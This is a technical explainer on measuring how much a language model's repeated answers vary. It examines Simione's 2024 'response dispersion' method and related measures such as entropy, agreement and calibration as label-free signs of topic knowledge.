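# The Spread of Repeated Answers as a Label-Free Measure of What a Language Model Knows About a Topic

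## Repeated answers as a substitute for an answer key

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and most such programs give different text when a user sends the same request twice. Since 2022, researchers have treated disagreement among a model's repeated answers to a question as a sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong. *No Dataset Needed for Downstream Knowledge Benchmarking* (Simione, 2024), an August 2024 preprint, uses this variation to compare how well models know a topic. The method is to ask several models the same question about the topic many times and take the model whose answers vary least as the one that knows it best. Here, a model knows a topic to the extent that it answers factual questions about it correctly. The method is label-free, meaning that it needs no answer key and no grading.

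### How a model draws an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a process called sampling, the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

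*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two sentence openings to illustrate how repeated answers reflect a model's probabilities. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned Messi will give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so repeated draws name different ones. Someone who sees only the text can therefore learn something about the probabilities by drawing often enough. This is useful because many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text and may not reveal the probabilities.

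Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Spread, meaning how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, is a property of a model at a particular temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and the variation disappears, whatever the model knows. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) measured the effect of temperature on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied and less accurate, and spread was most useful for predicting errors at an intermediate temperature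 of 0.5.

A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In an example from the model maker Cohere's documentation, two separate requests to "say a random word" both return "onomatopoeia" when the seed is fixed at 45. Using a new seed for each request allows the answers to differ. Answers can sometimes differ even with a fixed seed, and OpenAI offers only "mostly deterministic" outputs in that case. OpenAI also says its models' outputs vary by default, so a user who sets no seed can still collect a varied set of answers.

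Simione's procedure assumes that the user can change the seed and send each request in a clean context, meaning a new conversation with none of the earlier answers in it. Without a clean context, the second answer would depend on the first. Simione judged that nearly every chatbot on the market met these conditions in 2024. Users have since lost some control over model settings. OpenRouter, the service through which Simione reached the models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. According to OpenAI's reference page for *Create chat completion*, support for settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Repeated sampling does not require these controls, but a user who compares two models may no longer be able to give both the same temperature.

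### What an answer key costs

Researchers usually test a model's knowledge of a topic with a question-answering benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Topic accuracy is the share of those questions the model answers correctly. A model that gets 160 of 200 questions about beekeeping right has a topic accuracy of 80%.

Many benchmarks exist, but few sort their questions by topic, as Simione points out, so someone choosing a model for a narrow subject will often find nothing suitable. An expert then has to write the questions, each with one defensible answer. Many questions are needed because a model whose true accuracy is 80% can score anywhere from the mid-seventies to the mid-eighties on a list of 100 through luck alone (the standard error is four percentage points). Two models of similar ability can therefore easily finish in the wrong order.

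The answers must then be graded against the key, and a program that looks for the key's exact wording can miss a right answer that a person would recognize at once. When asked which two countries share Victoria Falls, one model answered "zambia and zimbabwe" where the key had "zimbabwe and zambia". Simione needed a real benchmark to check the new method against and had 13,888 answers to grade. He graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and set 30 aside as too ambiguous. On the remaining 970, automatic text matching agreed with his grades 90.5% of the time. GPT-4, given the question and the key, agreed 98.4% of the time, and Simione used it to grade the whole set.

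That last figure weakens part of the case for the proposal. Once a key exists, a model can do most of the grading of short answers, so the remaining labour is mainly writing the key. Longer answers are harder to grade. Manakul and colleagues labelled 1,908 sentences from GPT-3's passages about people as accurate, partly inaccurate or entirely invented. Two people labelled 201 of these sentences, and their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.595 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

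### Two models, ten answers each

In an invented example, a publisher needs a model to help with a book on volcanoes and has two candidates, A and B. It asks each model ten times, in a new conversation each time, to name in one word its favourite thing to discuss about volcanoes. Model A answers "magma" eight times and "eruptions" twice. Model B answers "magma" twice and "Pompeii", "ash", "lava", "geysers", "Etna", "tectonics", "craters" and "obsidian" once each. Because A gave two different answers and B gave nine, the proposal predicts that A would do better on a volcano quiz, so the publisher can pick A without writing the quiz.

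None of the twenty answers is right or wrong, so there is nothing to grade. Simione chose an opinion question to best reveal the variety in a model's possible responses, and asked for one word because short answers are easier to compare. In the actual procedure, each model answers 100 times. The example doesn't rule out the opposite reading, that B names more things because its training text covered volcanoes more widely.

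Counting different words is a crude way to measure spread because it ignores that "lava" is much closer in meaning to "magma" than to "Pompeii". Text embeddings handle this better. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, usually computed by a separate model, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each answer is then a point in space, and spread is how the points scatter. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, plotted 30 answers to each of several requests this way. The correct answers tended to sit close together, and the incorrect ones lay further out or all over the plot. Response dispersion, Simione's measure of spread, is a count computed from such points.

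### Three questions that need separate evidence

People have used repeated answers to settle three different questions, and the literature often runs them together:

- Is this single answer right?
- Which of several models knows this topic better? This is a between-model comparison.
- Which of several topics does this model know better? This is a within-model comparison.

Simione's proposal is about comparing models, whereas most research on repeated answers is about judging single answers. A measure that works for single answers can still rank models wrongly. Define a model's agreement on a question as the share of its samples that match its most common answer, so high agreement means low spread. Suppose model A gets half the questions right, with 90% agreement on each question it gets right and 80% on each it gets wrong. Model B gets four-fifths right, with 70% agreement on each question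 it gets right and 50% on each it gets wrong. Within each model, agreement perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. But average agreement is 85% for A and 66% for B, so a user who chose the model with higher agreement would choose the less accurate one.

Something close to this happens with real models. In an audit by Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from three OpenAI models, 265,000 answers in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For every model, higher agreement on a question went with a better chance that the most common answer was right. The link was weak to moderate, with Spearman rank correlations between 0.20 and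 0.59. (Spearman's correlation compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.)

Agreement was a mixed guide to which model was more accurate. On GPQA, the mid-sized gpt-4.1-mini had higher agreement than the small gpt-4.1-nano (0.83 against 0.76) and higher accuracy (0.51 against 0.40). But the top model, gpt-4.1, had higher agreement than gpt-4.1-mini and no advantage in accuracy. Ding repeated that comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. Agreement was again higher for gpt-4.1 (0.89 against 0.82), while both models got 48% of the questions right. The audit put factual questions to one company's models, so it does not test opinion prompts. It does show that agreement can be informative about a model's individual answers and still fail to rank two models.

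Comparing topics within one model has a different problem, which is that agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. In the same audit, gpt-4.1-mini had an agreement of 0.82 on GPQA and 0.46 on AIME, with accuracies of 0.52 and 0.24, so agreement ranked the two benchmarks correctly. But part of the gap in agreement arises because GPQA questions have four options, so the most common answer must take at least a quarter of the samples, whereas AIME has a thousand possible answers and almost no such minimum. Opinion prompts have a similar problem, because there are more things to name about music than about sudoku. Comparing models on the same prompt avoids this problem, but training and settings can still concentrate one model's probabilities more than another's without making its answers more accurate.

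For single answers, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For spread, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more spread than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Models A and B in the arithmetic above would each score 1. Simione's main correlation, by contrast, is a Spearman correlation across ten models. It averages about −0.59 over the topics, and the minus sign means that models with more spread tended to score lower. Ding also reports Spearman correlations, so what a study tests depends on whether it ranks questions, models or topics, not on which statistic it uses.

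### From single questions to whole topics

The use of repeated answers in place of an answer key began as a by-product of a method for improving accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each problem up to 40 times and kept the most common final answer, which raised accuracy sharply. They also noticed that the share of attempts agreeing with the final answer closely tracked accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, and suggested that low agreement could be a sign that the model did not know the answer.

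A few months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the idea directly with 200 sampled answers per question. They computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. On trivia, entropy was lower on average when the model was right. On programming problems, entropy became a worse signal of correctness as models got larger, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. They concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of what a model knows, especially as models grow.

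Some variation is only a matter of wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning, so Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by meaning before measuring their entropy. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Manakul and colleagues showed that comparing sampled texts could reveal invented statements even without access to the model's probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (June 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues narrowed the goal to detecting wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the correct one on one run and a different one on the next. They warned that the method does not detect mistakes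 a model makes consistently.

All of this work asked a model factual questions and judged the answers one question, or one sentence, at a time. Simione instead used one opinion prompt per topic and ranked models by the result. In the earlier studies, each sampled answer was a possible answer to the question being studied, whereas a model's favourite thing to discuss about volcanoes doesn't answer any question on a volcano quiz. The earlier findings gave Simione a reason to try his method but hadn't tested it, and in 2024 the evidence that it worked came from his own trivia experiment.

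## How the spread of answers is measured

Simione's procedure turns a hundred one-word opinions into a single whole number for each model and topic. The user takes four steps:

1. Name a topic, such as "Animals" or "Music".
2. Ask the model the same question about that topic 100 times, with a different seed and a clean context each time.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, and stack the embeddings as the rows of a matrix.
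4. Count how many of the matrix's singular values, starting from the largest, it takes to explain 95% of the variation in the rows.

The count is the response dispersion. The user repeats the steps for every candidate model and picks the one with the lowest count.

The question in Simione's prompt is "what is your favorite thing to discuss related to the topic category of", followed by the topic's name. To keep the answer short, the rest of the prompt presents the request as a test of how well the model follows instructions. The model must answer in a single word, without notes, explanations or objections to the phrasing, and may not use the topic's own name. Without these instructions, one answer might be "I like to talk about XYZ" and the next "XYZ is nice to discuss", and a program comparing the texts would overstate the difference between two answers with the same content. A factual question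 with one famous answer would not work, because every competent model would give that answer a hundred times and the counts could not be used to rank the models.

### From answers to a count

An embedded answer is a point in space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the direction along which the hundred arrows together extend the most, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has a singular value σ, whose square is the sum of the squared lengths of the arrows along that direction. The response dispersion is then the smallest k for which

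(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) ≥ 0.95

Simione describes the count only in words, and this formula is the usual interpretation of "variance explained". Roughly, the count is the number of independent directions in which the answers differ noticeably.

Simione tried two embeddings. One was text-embedding-3-large, a commercial model from OpenAI whose embeddings reflect meaning. The other was "reference sentence similarity", a method he invented that runs on the user's computer and compares only spelling. It represents each answer as a list of its similarities to all 100 answers in the same batch. To compare two words, it counts the letters that must be deleted and inserted to turn one into the other, divides that count by the combined length of the words, and subtracts the result from 1. "Lava" becomes "java" with one deletion and one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.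 "Lava" and "magma" score only 0.44, although they name nearly the same substance.

Suppose a model's 100 answers about volcanoes are "magma" 70 times, "Pompeii" 20 times, "ash" 6 times, "geysers" 3 times and "Etna" once. Suppose also that the embedding treats the five words as completely unrelated, with arrows of length 1 at right angles to each other. The squared singular values are then the counts: 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1. The two largest add up to 90% of the total and the three largest to 96%, so the response dispersion is 3.

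If the similarity is 1 for identical words and 0 for different ones, the similarity matrix contains a block of ones for each word. A 70-by-70 block of ones has a singular value of 70, so the singular values are now 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1. Their squares are 4,900, 400, 36, 9 and 1. The first square is 91.7% of the total and the first two are 99.1%, so the count is 2. The similarity method in effect squares the frequencies, which gives common answers more weight and rare ones less. This makes no difference when all answers are equally common. For example, 25 unrelated words given four times each produce a count of 24 by either method.

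This probably explains a pattern in Simione's results. On the topic of animals, GPT-3.5 had a count of 16 with OpenAI's embeddings and 8 with edit similarity, and Gemini-Pro had 29 and 14. Codellama-70b, which had the most scattered answers, had 81 and 79. Edit similarity never gave a model a higher count than the embeddings did on any topic. The two methods still ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 on every topic.

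Simione does not say whether he centred the matrix (subtracted the average row from every row) before computing the singular values. Centring changes little in the example above, where the counts for the uneven split stay at 3 and 2 and the count for the 25 words drops from 24 to 23. It matters much more when different answers have something in common, as most words do when compared by spelling. For 100 different answers in which every pair has an edit similarity of 0.3, the count without centring is 1, the lowest possible, because what the answers share makes up 95.1% of the total. Centring removes the shared part and raises the count to 95, the highest possible for 100 answers. Codellama-70b's edit-similarity counts ranged from 79 to 85, which suggests that Simione either centred the matrix or added up the singular values without squaring them. Anyone repeating the procedure has to choose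 whether to centre, and different choices can give incompatible counts for the same answers.

### Other measures on the same answers

The count is an unusual choice. Most researchers use agreement or entropy, and neither requires an embedding. For the uneven split, the share of answers that match the most common one is 0.70. The probability that two answers drawn at random coincide is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.06² + 0.03² + 0.01², or about 0.53. Entropy is

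H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of each answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the split has an entropy of about 0.89 nats.

Semantic entropy applies the same formula after grouping answers by meaning. If the five words all differ in meaning, the result is still 0.89. If the words given 20 and 6 times were "eruption" and "eruptions", they would merge into one group of 26 and the result would drop to 0.75. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual grouping rule, which is that two texts share a meaning if each implies the other. This rule works well for full answers to factual questions but is harder to apply to one-word opinions, since it is unclear what it would take for "magma" to imply "lava".

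Like counting different words, agreement and entropy ignore how different the answers are from each other. Kernel measures fix this by using a table of similarities between all pairs of answers and taking the entropy of its eigenvalues. If different words have zero similarity, the result is again 0.89, and it falls gradually as two words become more alike, so nobody has to decide whether they count as the same. But the user has more settings to choose and the result is harder to interpret, as McCabe and colleagues point out about one such measure.

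Another group of measures uses the determinant, which corresponds to the volume that the embedded answers span. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) proves that, under a simple model of clustered answers, this volume grows as the clusters move apart. But two identical answers make the volume, and so the determinant, zero. *Semantic Volume* (2025) therefore adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the diagonal of the matrix before taking the logarithm of the determinant. Applied to the hundred one-word answers without first reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions, as the method normally does, this gives about −2,177. Nearly all of that comes from the 95 repeats, each of which contributes about −23. Changing the split to 96/1/1/1/1 would move the result by less than 6, while a sixth word given only once would move it by about 23. So for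 short answers that often repeat, the measure does little more than count the different answers. It is better suited to long answers, which rarely repeat exactly.

A simpler option is the average squared distance of the embedded answers from their mean, called the trace of the covariance matrix. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe how variable a model's responses are. With unrelated words, it equals one minus the probability that two answers are the same, so here it is 0.47.

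The table gives the values for both examples, again on the assumption that different words are completely unrelated.

| Measure | 70/20/6/3/1 | 25 words, 4 times each | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response dispersion, ordinary embeddings | 3 | 24 | The last 5% of the variation, and how evenly the answers divide among the directions counted |
| Response dispersion, edit similarity | 2 | 24 | The same, and also meaning |
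| Number of different answers | 5 | 25 | How often each answer occurs |
| Share of the most common answer | 0.70 | 0.04 | How the remaining answers are distributed |
| Probability that two answers coincide | 0.53 | 0.04 | How different the answers are |
| Entropy | 0.89 | 3.22 | How different the answers are |
| Semantic entropy | 0.89 | 3.22 | Distances between groups of meaning |
| Log-determinant | −2,177 | −1,692 | Most of the information about frequency |
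| Trace of the covariance | 0.47 | 0.96 | Whether the answers scatter in few directions or many |

The response dispersion count is coarse at low values, and the stronger models in Simione's test often had low values. With ordinary embeddings and unrelated words, a model has a count of 2 whether it splits its answers between two words 50/50 or 94/6. At 95/5 the count drops to 1, the same as for a model that always gives the same answer. Entropy and agreement would give different values for all four cases.

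### How well the measures match human judgement

Any similarity-based measure needs a program to score how alike two answers are. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared such programs with people. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 100 prompts from three open models, and 2,976 participants rated pairs of responses for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged the ratings after dropping the highest and lowest.

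Wu and colleagues tested four automatic scores, two that compare shared runs of words and two that use embeddings. Across all pairs, the scores' Spearman correlations with the human ratings were between 0.71 and 0.75. When they combined the pairs into one consistency score for each response, the best method reached about 0.80. They concluded that the automatic measures track people's judgements but can't replace them.

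The correlation with human ratings depended heavily on the prompts. Half were reading-comprehension questions from a standard research dataset, and half were requests that real users had sent to chatbots. For Meta's Llama model, the best score correlated with human ratings at 0.91 on the research questions and 0.70 on the real requests. The responses averaged about 53 tokens, so Simione's one-word answers are probably easier to compare. But the study did not include one-word answers or the two embeddings that Simione used, so it is unknown how closely his counts match a person's sense of variety.

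### Many questions, a few repeats each

Simione uses all 100 calls on one prompt, so the result could depend heavily on that prompt. An alternative is to collect many factual questions on the topic, ask each one a few times, and average the agreement across questions. This requires writing the questions but not their answers, so the method remains label-free.

With a fixed number of calls, more questions means fewer repeats of each. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, worked out the balance for yes-or-no questions. If p is the probability that the model answers yes, its self-consistency error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, or in other words the chance that a fresh answer differs from the model's usual one. It ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to 0.5, when the answer is a coin toss. The user asks m questions n times each, takes the share of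 minority answers to each question, and averages these shares. Nowak proved that the expected squared error of this average is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from which questions the user happened to pick. The second arises because a small number of repeats makes a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a question, and the user asks it twice. The answers match half the time, giving an estimated error of 0, and differ half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is therefore 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. Adding more questions doesn't fix this, because the estimate is biased downward on every question. The last term is sampling noise and is usually small.

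For a budget of B calls, the bound is lowest when

m = √(πB/8) ≈ 0.63√B and n = √(8B/π) ≈ 1.60√B

The number of questions and the number of times each is asked therefore both grow as the square root of the budget. With 1,000 calls, the user should ask roughly 20 questions 50 times each. With the 100 calls that Simione used for each model and topic, the split would be roughly 6 questions asked 16 times each.

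These figures minimize a worst-case bound, so they are not always the best choice. The term for too few repeats assumes that every question is a coin toss. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time to most questions, a few repeats are enough, and it is better to use the calls on more questions. The square-root rule also depends on the measure. Having few repeats does not bias the share of matching pairs, because two answers to the coin-toss question match half the time, which is the true probability of a match. Someone who averages matching pairs can therefore keep the number of repeats small and let almost all of a larger budget go to new questions. Nowak also assumes that the calls are independent, which would be false if a provider stored an answer and returned it again.

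### What changes the number when knowledge does not

Temperature has the most direct effect. Suppose each of the five volcano words is a single token, and their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the expected shares are about 92%, 7%, 1% and almost nothing for the other two, and the count falls from 3 to 2. At a temperature of 2, the shares are about 46%, 25%, 14%, 10% and 6%, and the count rises to 5. Simione used a temperature of 0 for the trivia questions but does not give the temperature for the 100 opinion answers. If he used the default, it may have differed between models. Wu and colleagues kept the default settings because they found no consensus in earlier work on the best temperature for measuring uncertainty.

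The number of samples also affects these measures. Response dispersion can be as high as 95 for 100 answers but can't exceed 10 for 10 answers, so counts from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Entropy computed from the observed shares is too low on average, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard large-sample approximation of this shortfall, (r − 1)/(2n) nats, where r is the number of possible answers and n is the number of samples. For 100 samples, that is 0.02 nats with 5 possible answers and 0.12 with 25. Since the shortfall is larger for the model with more varied answers, small samples tend to make two models look more alike than they are.

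Statisticians can reduce this bias, but *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. One correction comes from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species they failed to see. If k different answers appear in n samples and f of them appear only once, the estimated number of possible answers is kn/(n − f). The publisher's model B, from the earlier example, gave nine different answers in ten tries, eight of them once, so the estimate is 9 × 10/(10 − 8) = 45. Model A gave two different answers, each more than once, so its estimate stays at 2.

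McCabe and colleagues combined this correction with another based on how similar the answers are, and tested the result on five models. They compared its estimates with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities, which was the best available stand-in for the true value. With ten samples, the uncorrected entropy was too low on average. On a set of biomedical questions, many of which had several correct answers, its mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. The combined correction reduced this to between 0.69 and 0.83, which is still a large error for someone trying to tell two similar models apart with ten answers each.

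Longer answers give a model more chances to vary. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), researchers asked several chatbots each question three times. All three answers were more likely to match when the researchers asked for a single word. So a model that ignores Simione's length instruction and adds a sentence of explanation may get a higher count just because its answers are longer.

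Setting a seed does not fully control the variation either. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed, which in theory should make every run identical. On college mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions. On a task about humorous changes to band and film names, it did so for 95% of the questions, but it never produced identical text in all ten runs. Answers were again less stable when outputs were longer. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs were identical every time. They suspect that the variation comes from techniques that let providers serve many users at once. Some of the measured spread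 may therefore come from the provider's computers, although at ordinary temperatures this part is probably small compared with the variation from sampling.

By late 2026, users of several leading models could no longer choose the temperature. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, accepts no custom temperature and does not return token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Amazon's cloud service, AWS, requires users of two Anthropic models to leave the temperature unset or set it to 1.0, according to its documentation pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without returning an error.

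A fixed temperature can even help if the user knows its value. To compare a Claude Fable model with an open model, for example, the user can set the open model's temperature to 1.0 to match. Another difficulty is that the Fable models always reason before answering, and the user can adjust only their effort setting. Random choices during the reasoning can change the final word, so the effort setting may affect the spread much as temperature does. The results from Simione's ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, don't show how large that effect would be.

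### Representation dispersion

Representation dispersion has a very similar name to the spread of answers, but a higher value is a good sign rather than a bad one. It is the average distance between the vectors that a model computes internally as it reads many different passages, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped 100,000 passages of 512 tokens each by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The passages that a model predicted better had more widely dispersed vectors. This held for several families of models and for encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers.

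The two measures are easy to confuse because both are label-free and researchers have proposed both for choosing between models. Li and colleagues ranked nine versions of the Qwen model by a related quantity, computed from the vectors for digits and ordinary words, and the order exactly matched the models' ranking by accuracy on mathematics problems. The more accurate models had more dispersion, whereas Simione looks for the model with less.

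A model can have low response dispersion and high representation dispersion without contradiction, because the two terms refer to different things. Response dispersion is the variation among many answers to one prompt, and anyone who can send the prompt can measure it. Representation dispersion is the separation between a model's internal vectors for many different texts, and measuring it requires access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that keeps different contexts further apart can predict the next token more confidently. If so, the two could well occur together.

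## Why spread should fall as knowledge rises

Simione's case for response dispersion is short. Sharper contrast among a model's logits should mean a surer model, and a surer model ought to have more factual knowledge, "assuming the information it was trained on is truthful". Getting from there to a hundred one-word opinions takes a further step, which Simione assumes without arguing for it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

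1. A model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on one answer.
2. Concentrated probability produces low spread.
3. The answer on which the probability concentrates is usually true, because training text is mostly true and errors scatter.
4. Spread on one opinion question about a topic reflects spread over the topic's facts.

### What it means to know a topic

Topic accuracy uses the most lenient test of whether a model knows a fact, which is a single correct answer. Simione asked each model each trivia question once, with the seed at 0 and the temperature at 0.2. A low temperature favours the model's most likely answer, so topic accuracy measured this way is close to the share of questions on which that answer is right.

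A stricter test requires a correct answer every time. *When to Trust Context* (2025) grades facts by drawing 32 answers to each question. A fact counts as highly known if at least 28 are right, maybe known if 10 to 27 are, weakly known if 1 to 9 are, and unknown if none are. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues also vary the question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They ask about each fact in two wordings and in two directions (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club), and draw eight answers to each version. They count a fact as known only if most of the model's gradable answers to each of the four questions are right.

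Knowledge could also mean that the model holds the answer in some recoverable form. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair right answers with wrong ones and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the model scores the right answer higher. They object to judging a model by a single answer because that answer can change with the wording of the question or how tokens are sampled. They also found answers that a model's internal state ranked first but that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

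These definitions give very different results. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to reason first.

Repeated sampling only shows what a model produces, so spread cannot measure facts that the model stores but never outputs. Spread is closest to the every-time test, whereas topic accuracy uses the one-answer test, so models with the same topic accuracy can differ in spread. Suppose model C has an 80% chance of being right on every question, while model D is always right on the same 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a topic accuracy of 80%, but two answers to the same question are both right 64% of the time for C and 80% of the time for D, so C will tend to show more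 spread.

### Repetition in the training text

There is good evidence that models learn facts through repetition. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

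The count of matching documents is a rough measure. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who had the source text for a second set of questions did best on the rare ones. To test whether matching documents cause higher accuracy, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the matching documents for a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that originally had many matching documents.

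The evidence so far concerns whether the model's answer was right, not how probable the model made it. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the premise because it measures perplexity, which depends directly on the model's probabilities. It estimated how densely the training data covered a given piece of text, and found that this density explained a significant part of the variation in perplexity. Adding paraphrases of test questions to the data used for further training raised the density, and the increase predicted how much performance improved.

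Newer models can store a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The first premise can therefore fail if "learned" means stored, because a model may not put most of its probability on a stored fact when asked about it. The premise is true by definition if "learned" means that most sampled answers are right. This distinction matters little for the proposal, since a quiz also tests only what a model can recall.

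A model's answers can also concentrate when it hasn't learned the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, a 2024 paper, fills sentence templates with facts about made-up people and collects the cases where a model still predicts confidently. The model cannot have learned anything about these people from its training text, so its confidence has to come from a shortcut. One such shortcut might be to infer someone's native language from the sound of their name.

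The second premise follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the most likely answer has probability q, the chance that two sampled answers match is between q² and q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.81 to 0.82 when q = 0.9. The main exception is a model that gives the same answer in different words, but this matters less when answers are one word long.

### Why the favoured answer is usually right

A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so low spread indicates knowledge only if high-probability answers are usually correct. One reason to expect this is that base models, which have had only pretraining (learning to predict a large body of text), tend to be calibrated. For repeated answers, this means that among questions where the most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, that answer is correct 70% of the time.

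Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a model's most common answer should be right about as often as the model gives it. Suppose the most common answer took 70% of the samples on some group of questions but was right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of that answer across the whole group would then improve the model's predictions of the training text. Pretraining should already have made this easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone roughly how its answers will be distributed. The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Calibration often failed after training with rewards, and when models reasoned step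 by step on mathematics problems.

If a model is calibrated, the average share of its samples that give the most common answer, taken over a set of questions, equals the share of questions on which that answer is right. A user could then estimate the model's accuracy on a topic from the samples, without an answer key. However, the model would have to be calibrated on that topic's questions alone, and the chatbots that most people want to compare have had further training after pretraining, which can weaken calibration.

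Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supply another part of the case, which concerns facts that a model has rarely or never seen. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because the training text repeats it. Most people's birthdays appear once or not at all, and no pattern would let a model work them out. Let s be the singleton rate, the share of N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For birthdays, where each question has 364 wrong answers, the researchers' theorem implies that with at least 99% probability

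error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration and is close to zero after ordinary pretraining. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, at least 18% of the model's answers about birthdays will be wrong. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. *Innovation* (2026) gives the related result that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the missing mass, which is the probability of coming across a fact that the training text left out.

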